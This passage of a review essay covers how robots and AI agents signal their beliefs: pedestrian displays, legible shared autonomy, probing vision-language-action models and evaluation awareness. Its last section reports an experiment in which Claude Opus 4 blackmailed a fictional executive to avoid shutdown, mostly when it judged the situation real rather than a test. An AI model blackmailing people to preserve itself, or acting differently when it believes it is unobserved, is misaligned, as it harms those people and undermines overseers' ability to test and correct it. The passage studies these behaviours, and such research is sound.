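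Across all trials, people rated their trust in the display at 4.29 and their confidence in the car at 3.79. The display depends on what the car perceives and decides, so people should not have had more trust in it than confidence in the car.

Both experiments used signals about what the car would do. A message that the car has *seen* the pedestrian is less useful to her, because she must also know that it yields to people it has seen. She must also be sure that the message is meant for her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a light might come on because the car has detected and is yielding to someone else, which would dangerously mislead a pedestrian who thought it was meant for her. With several cars, it would be even harder to tell who is signalling to whom. Wilbrink and Oehl studied this situation in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, using both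 light signals and augmented reality.

### Showing a guess about a person's goal through movement

People can judge a robot's belief more easily when the belief is about themselves. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out which object she wants and helps her reach it. She knows which object she wants, so if she can tell what the robot has guessed, she can tell whether the guess is right.

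A helpful movement may not reveal the robot's guess about which object the user wants. If a cup stands next to a box of tissues, the shortest path to one looks much like the shortest path to the other, so the user cannot tell whether to let go of the joystick. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the arm exaggerate its movement to make its guess obvious.

The robot has a model of how people steer, in which they tend to choose movements that bring the arm closer to their goal with little effort. From this model it calculates P(*a* | *g*), the probability that someone with goal *g* would make movement *a*. If *g*\* is the goal the robot thinks most likely, the legibility of a movement is

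L(*a*) = log P(*a* | *g*\*) − log max P(*a* | *g*),

where the maximum runs over all the other goals. If a movement has a probability of 0.2 for both the tissues and the cup, its legibility is zero. If it has 0.3 for the tissues and 0.1 for the cup, its legibility is log 3, or about 1.1. At each step, the robot picks the movement that maximises

λL(*a*) + Q(*a*),

where Q(*a*) is minus the distance that would remain to *g*\*. With λ at zero the robot takes the shortest path, and a larger λ makes it swing further to one side to show where it is going.

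The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. The user's share of control starts at 60 per cent and can fall to 20 per cent. If the robot were 90 per cent confident and halfway through the range of distances over which the share changes, she would have 45 per cent. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people tried this on a screen with two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and they had to say which target the robot had inferred. They were right 54 per cent of the time when the robot took the shortest path, which is close to chance, 96 per cent with a moderate λ, and 99 per cent with λ twice as large. But some found the larger value too assertive, and it did not raise their ratings of how well they had worked with the robot.

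Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The legible movements reduced their joystick input by 27 per cent and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Reaching the box took 12 per cent longer, about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask participants what it had inferred, because stopping it midway could have been unsafe.

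Liu and colleagues did not directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Its clear movement would reveal the mistake sooner, but the robot would also have more control, so the user might find it harder to correct. This is the most important case to test next, and testing it would also show whether people read the robot's guess or just assume it matches their own goal.

### Reading the person's reply

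The robot can also state its guess outright. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) displayed the probability the robot gave to each possible goal. In the first two experiments, with 25 people online and 10 using a real arm, people gave the robot less input when they could see these percentages. Hoegerman and colleagues also report that people were more likely to step in when the robot had guessed wrong.

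This means that the same push on the joystick carries different information once the person has seen the robot's guess. If the screen gives the fork a probability of 90 per cent and she wants the fork, she can let go. If she keeps pushing, she may want something else. The researchers built this into the robot's model of the user by assuming that she acts to keep the following cost low:

C(*a*, *g*) = change in distance to *g* + *b*(*g*) × size of *a*.

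Here *a* is her input and *b*(*g*) is the displayed probability of goal *g*. Without a display, the full size of the input counts towards the cost *C*, whatever the goal. With a display, effort adds most to *C* when the robot already gives her goal a high probability. The robot then sets each goal's new probability in proportion to *b*(*g*) × exp(−β*C*), where β is how consistently the robot's model assumes she keeps *C* low.

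Suppose a spoon with a probability of 10 per cent lies right beside the fork, so that a push brings the arm equally close to both. In the standard model, the push is not evidence for one over the other. With the new cost, if each push has size 1 and β is 1, the first push raises the spoon's probability to about 20 per cent and the second raises it to 31 per cent, because the robot treats her continued effort as disagreement. If she lets go, the robot treats that as agreement and gradually takes more control.

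Twelve people tested this on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching the salt and bringing it to a plate. They used a robot without a display, one with a display and the standard model, and one with a display and the new model. The robot with the display and the new model needed significantly less input than the other two in all three tasks, and people rated it better for control and for predicting their goals. Since two of the robots had the same display, part of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the reply. But ten of the twelve people had used robots before, and all came from one university community, so newcomers might respond to the percentages less consistently.

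### Which part of a plan to tell first

A robot with a long plan can't recite all of it to everyone who passes. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, have it choose the steps that best distinguish its plan from the others a listener might think possible. The value of mentioning an action *o* is

log P(*o* | actual plan) − log (average P(*o* | plan)),

where the average runs over all the plans the listener considers, weighted by how likely she thinks them. An action that belongs to every plan is worth nothing. If a robot is equally likely to leave by any of three doors, naming the door is worth log 3, or 1.58 bits. An action that is not in the plan has a value of minus infinity, so the robot never mentions one.

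Ten people tested the method on drawings of a warehouse in which a robot had to collect two objects and leave through a door. They read the robot's plan one sentence at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options. When the most informative steps came first, they were right 85 per cent of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. They needed half the plan to reach that accuracy when the steps came in reverse order, and almost the whole plan in the normal order.

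The method assumes that the robot knows what the listener considers possible, and it leaves out how the robot forms its beliefs from its sensors. It is also designed to reveal the robot's goal, which may not be what a bystander needs most. In one scenario, the robot's first message was that it would pick up a red circle, but its first movement was into the central corridor, and a person standing there would rather be told about that movement.

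A full list of planned steps can help people who gave a robot its task find where the plan departs from what they asked for. Some participants in *SHRIMP* (2026) used the list this way, and participants rated the robot as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its planned steps than when they could not.

### Commands, reasons and doubts

A statement about a robot's internal state doesn't help if the listener doubts it. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with a task in which a person and a robot had to carry a table through a door. The robot needed to face the door so that its camera could see the way out, but the researchers set up the task so that people would prefer the opposite direction. Participants watched the robot on video and clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table. If the person and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move.

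The robot's planner estimated how willing each person was to change direction. The robot could insist, give in or, in some versions, speak. It did not always need to speak, so some participants never heard the sentence for their group. The table shows how many people ended up doing it the robot's way. The first comparison covered 151 people. The researchers added the second and third statements in follow-up experiments.

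| What the robot could say | Changed to the robot's way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did significantly better than silence or the "I think I know" statement, which did not differ significantly from each other. Sounding more certain did not help significantly either, but the camera explanation did better than "I think I know".

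Several participants were suspicious of the robot's claim to know best. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". The claim included nothing they could check, while the camera explanation gave them a specific fact about the robot. One participant commented that they had preferred the other direction only until they learned about the camera.

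Nikolaidis and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the vague claim failed to retain people's trust. Their test failed to show that trust was equal to that in the silent group, but this does not establish that trust fell. The camera explanation changed what people did but did not significantly raise their trust.

The robot was right in every version of the experiment, so following it was always the better choice. Everyone in the command group followed it, even though it gave no reason for the command. If the robot had been wrong, obeying it would have been overtrust, and people would have had less information to help them spot the mistake than if the robot had mentioned its camera.

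### How accurate a belief signal must be

People can make good use of a belief signal when they already know the truth and only need to find out what the robot believes. The joystick user knows which object she wants, and the driver can see the lorry, so a signal that accurately shows the robot's wrong belief warns them in time to act. When a robot signals "I know the best way", people cannot check the claim, so it can change their trust without improving their ability to predict the robot.

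A signal's accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well it matches what the robot believes or will do, so a robot with poor perception can still have an accurate signal. A display that shows percentages is accurate if guesses shown at 90 per cent are right nine times in ten.

How accurate the signal must be depends on how serious a mistake is. Suppose that keeping hold of the joystick delays the user by one second, and letting go when the robot has guessed wrong delays her by five. She should then let go if the guess is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. For the pedestrian in the theory section, the limit on errors is 1 per cent of the times the lamp lights.

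People can't establish that from their own experience. The participants in Leeds had seen the light come on correctly 18 times before it failed. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 15 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, a pedestrian would need to see 299 correct lights in a row, keep count, and start again whenever the software changed. Manufacturers and regulators can run that many tests, but pedestrians will mostly judge by the last few cars they met.

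## Robots and agents run by learned models: measuring which situation they act on

A manufacturer can test a belief signal only if its engineers can find the belief in the software. In a conventional robot they can, because a programmer created a variable such as "part present", which can control a lamp. Many newer robots run on neural networks, which learn from examples how to turn camera images into movements. Nobody wrote a list of modes for such a network, so it may have no ready-made variable to connect to the lamp.

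A *vision-language-action model* takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and produces the robot's next movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model of this kind, processes each image through 33 layers, each of which produces lists of 4,096 numbers. These numbers are the internal state *s*. Unlike the pedestrian in the earlier example, who couldn't see the car's internal state, an engineer can print all of these numbers, but still can't tell from reading them whether the robot has registered that it is holding the soup.

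The policy is just as hard to read, which is why Huang and colleagues taught it through critical states.

### Reading facts from a network's activity

*Probing* is a way to look for a particular fact in the numbers. To find out whether a network registers that the gripper is holding a bowl, researchers run the robot and record its internal activity **h** at each moment, along with whether it really was holding the bowl. They then fit a simple classifier,

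p = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They choose the weights **w** and the constant b so that p is near 1 when the robot holds the bowl and near 0 when it doesn't, then test the classifier on new runs. The robot's own network stays unchanged.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used probes on OpenVLA in ten simulated tasks where the arm had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The probes were used to detect relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and facts about the action, such as whether the arm had grasped the bowl. In most layers they were more than 90 per cent accurate. Lu and colleagues also displayed the results live beside the camera picture, which shows that a state display can be built for a network that has no named states.

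The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks varied little, with most objects staying in the same places and the plate always being the destination. They excluded facts that were true in less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the recorded moments, but for a fact that was true 5 per cent of the time, a probe that always predicted "false" would still have been 95 per cent accurate.

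They also recorded only successful runs and took the correct answers from the simulator. In a successful run, what the robot has registered mostly matches the true state, so these tests can't separate the two. A better test would be a run in which the bowl slips out of the gripper and the arm continues to the plate as if it were still holding the bowl. A probe that reads the robot's belief should then output "grasped", although the gripper is empty.

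In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) probed four models on recordings from simulated and real robots. The probes detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open, and they explained between 81 and 100 per cent of the variation in the arm's position. They were consistently worse at predicting the movement the model was about to command, especially on recordings of real robots. A bystander needs to know that movement more than the arm's position, which is already visible.

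Prediction is harder partly because a robot changes what it sees by moving. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the network's activity influences the robot's actions, which change the physical situation and therefore the network's activity at the next step. They found representations from which a probe can recover how a physical quantity will develop if the robot makes a given series of movements. That is closer to what a bystander needs, though she would also have to know which movements the robot will choose.

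### Facts that are present but don't drive the action

In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues changed only the object named in the instruction and kept the scene the same. For example, a robot that had learned to fetch the tomato sauce in a scene was told to fetch the barbecue sauce, which was also visible and within reach. In simulation, four models went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the new one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. Two of the models also controlled real arms, which went for the old object in 81 and 94 per cent of trials.

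Yet probes on those two models identified the newly named object almost perfectly. A display driven by such a probe would show "barbecue sauce" while the arm reached for the tomato sauce, so someone who trusted the display would keep her hand away from the wrong bottle.

Suppose, for example, that the network's activity includes one number for the object named in the instruction and another for the object the robot usually fetches in this scene. If the two always agreed in training, the network could learn to base the robot's movement on the second number alone, and a probe could still read the first one perfectly. The mismatch would appear only when somebody asked for something other than the usual object.

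Jiang and colleagues found that changing the instruction altered the models' intermediate calculations, and that replacing it with a random sentence made the models fail more often. The instruction therefore had some influence, but too little to redirect the arm. The researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar split. A probe on the late layers of five models could identify, with over 99 per cent accuracy, what kind of instruction the model had received. But when they told one of the models, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Instructions mattered more when the scene allowed several tasks. Without any instruction, another model succeeded in 96 per cent of trials where the scene made the task obvious, but in only 12 per cent where it didn't.

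To find out which of a model's internal activity drives a movement, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the movement changes. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task and copied it into two late layers while a real arm was supposed to be doing another task. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

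They then moved the object the arm had picked up in the recording by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old place and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there. The copied activity therefore stood for a place rather than an object, and a display that labelled it "toy" would have been misleading. Without the copied activity, the arm went to the object's new position, so the robot does not normally ignore where things are. The two layers are close to the network's output, so they may hold a nearly finished movement rather than anything like a belief.

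Some facts that a probe can read do affect behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues shifted π0.5's activity along the direction **w** that their probe had found, just far enough to change the probe's output. This raised the share of trials in which a real robot arm picked up a mug of coffee by the handle from 14 to 74 per cent. Asking for the handle in the instruction raised it only to 46 per cent. When the arm had to put either a banana or a metal fork in a blender, the same method raised its choice of the banana from 52 to 100 per cent of 50 trials.

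Designers therefore have to test each fact separately before displaying it. Quick approximate tests may not be enough, because *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that they can underestimate the effect of a part of the network.

### Robots that explain what they are doing

Some models write a short plan or description of the scene before they act. Anyone can understand this text, but it is not a reliable sign of the model's state, because it can disagree with the movement even though the same network produces both.

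In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write down each step of a household task before carrying it out in simulation. On familiar tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. In one example, the model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

To fix this, the researchers made the robot follow the plan it had written. The model proposed ten series of movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and a second model compared the results with the written plan. The robot carried out the first series that matched the plan. This raised success by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of familiar tasks. It would also help a bystander, who could rely on the written plan to predict the robot's movements even if the plan were wrong. However, the predictions came from the simulator itself,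 and a real robot would need a good enough model of its surroundings to replace it.

In driving, the text and the movement disagree more often. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared six versions of a model that describes the scene, gives a reason, names a manoeuvre and then plots a path. On about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany, a second AI model, Gemini, judged whether each step fitted the one before:

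| Does this fit? | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| The description and the camera picture | 46% | 77% |
| The reason and the description | 68% | 90% |
| The manoeuvre and the reason | 95% | 97% |
| The path and the manoeuvre | 52% | 83% |
| The path and the reason | 38% | 71% |
| All of these | 25% | 61% |

The text was more consistent internally than with the road or the path. A passenger who read "slowing for the cyclist, so yield" would find nothing odd in the sentence, even if the description did not match the road or the path did not match the manoeuvre.

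Gemini's judgements agreed with those of most human judges in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, so the broad pattern is probably right. The ranking of the versions is less certain, because Foutter and colleagues had trained the most consistent version to score well with a critic trained on Gemini's judgements. That gave this version an advantage when Gemini was the judge.

They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, a version of the model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The version trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded correctly in 7.6 per cent of scenes, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes against three. The models had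 never seen AI-generated images, so these results are weak evidence of how they would handle a real cyclist.

A driving model's written reasoning may have no influence on the path it plans, even when the two agree. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this by replacing the models' reasoning with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate. The planned paths hardly changed as long as the models had the camera pictures or a record of the car's recent movement. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test in which researchers remove from the scene an object mentioned in the reasoning, then check whether the reasoning and the path both change.

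Text that has no influence on the path can still be a useful signal, because the network produces both from the same pictures, and on ordinary roads they may usually agree. But passengers will learn to trust the text on those roads, and may then rely on it in an unusual scene where it no longer matches the path.

### Making the robot act as the person expects

Displays and explanations are meant to correct a person's idea of the robot's state. In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) instead changed the state that the policy acts on, so that the person's expectation came true. They call the method Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA).

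They give the example of a woman whose robot arm often carries cups of tea for her. To water her flowers, she lets the arm carry a cup of water along the flower bed while she turns its wrist to pour. She expects it to keep moving steadily, as it always has. But the policy has learned never to spill and has had little training with tilted cups, so the arm may move erratically.

IODA stores the set D of states that occurred while the user was watching the robot work normally. A detector checks whether the current state *s* is unlike anything in D. If it is, the robot looks for the closest stored state,

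*s′* = argmin d(*s*, *x*) over all *x* in D,

and takes the action π(*s′*) instead of π(*s*). The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two states' values. Suppose a state consists only of the cup's position in centimetres and its tilt in degrees, and the cup is at 40 with a tilt of 90. A stored state at 40 with no tilt is 90 away, and one at 60 with a tilt of 5 is 20 + 85 = 105 away. The robot picks the first and moves on as if the cup were upright. These numbers are invented, and with other units a different state might be closest.

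In the theory section's equation, the person's forecast stays the same and the robot's action moves closer to it. The state term shrinks even though she has learned nothing about the robot's actual state.

Eighteen people tried this with a real robot arm, which had to pour a cup of beads evenly into five containers. Each person used three versions of the robot: the unaltered policy, one that stopped moving along whenever the cup was spilling, and IODA. The researchers added up how many grams each container fell short of 68. IODA had the smallest total and matched people's expectations best. It did far better than the unaltered policy, but only slightly better than the version that stopped.

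People poured better when the robot behaved as they expected, which Sheidlower and colleagues take as support for designing robots to match people's expectations. But participants rated the robot after pouring, so some may have rated it higher because the task had gone well. Some also learned to work with the robot's odd behaviour. Five people using the unaltered policy found that they could wait until the cup was near the end of the flower bed, tilt it, and pour as the arm moved back.

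IODA can be dangerous because the robot acts on a state that its own sensors show to be false. If the cup held hot coffee and someone had tilted it by accident, the robot that stopped would limit the spill, while IODA would keep moving along the table. The harm could be worse if a hand were in the arm's path. If the user has only watched the arm move through empty space, the closest familiar state has no hand in it, so the robot would act as if the hand weren't there. The study used beads and did not test such cases. A designer could reduce the risk by replacing only the values that the user is deliberately changing, such as the tilt, and keeping the sensor readings for people and obstacles.

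### Language models that may take a test for real

A language model can also work as an *agent*, which reads email, runs programs and takes other actions on a computer. Its actions can depend on whether it classifies its situation as real or as a test. This matters to its testers because they want to predict what it will do in real use.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it could discover that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test.

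If the model's statements reflect what it acted on, a single overall rate can badly mislead a tester. Suppose that it says "test" in 80 per cent of runs. The overall blackmail rate is then

0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1 ≈ 16 per cent.

If it nearly always took such a situation to be real in actual use, the rate would be more than three times as high, even though its policy was the same. The tester's measurement would be correct only for the mixture of states that occurred in the test.

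But the comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not decide at random which runs the model would call real. Something else in its reasoning might have led it both to call the situation real and to blackmail the executive. Every run was a test, so the model was wrong whenever it called the situation real.

Probing can look for the belief without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 200 messages people had sent to chatbots and 200 prompts from evaluations, and tested whether a probe could distinguish the two kinds from a model's activity as it read them. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 on at least one layer, which means that it would give a random test prompt a higher value than a random real message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The separation became clearer after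 the stage of training in which models learn from example answers.

That score is well above chance but too low to establish how a model represents its situation in any one conversation. The probe may also be detecting only the style of the prompts, since evaluation prompts often read like exam questions. A network can encode that style without acting on it, just as the robots encoded "barbecue sauce" but reached for the tomato sauce.

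The same research scored 3,000 answers from each of six models for any mention of being tested. Models whose activity separated tests from real use more clearly tended to mention being tested more often. A model's statements are therefore some evidence of whether it has detected a test, but it can detect one without mentioning it, and it can write "this is a test" simply because the prompt raised the question.

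A model's stated belief is only a signal of its state, and testers can overtrust it as a pedestrian can overtrust a lamp. An agent may be acting on the belief that it is being tested even if it doesn't mention a test. To check, researchers would have to change the internal activity that seems to represent the belief and see whether the agent's behavior changes, as Buurmeijer and colleagues did with the mug and the fork.
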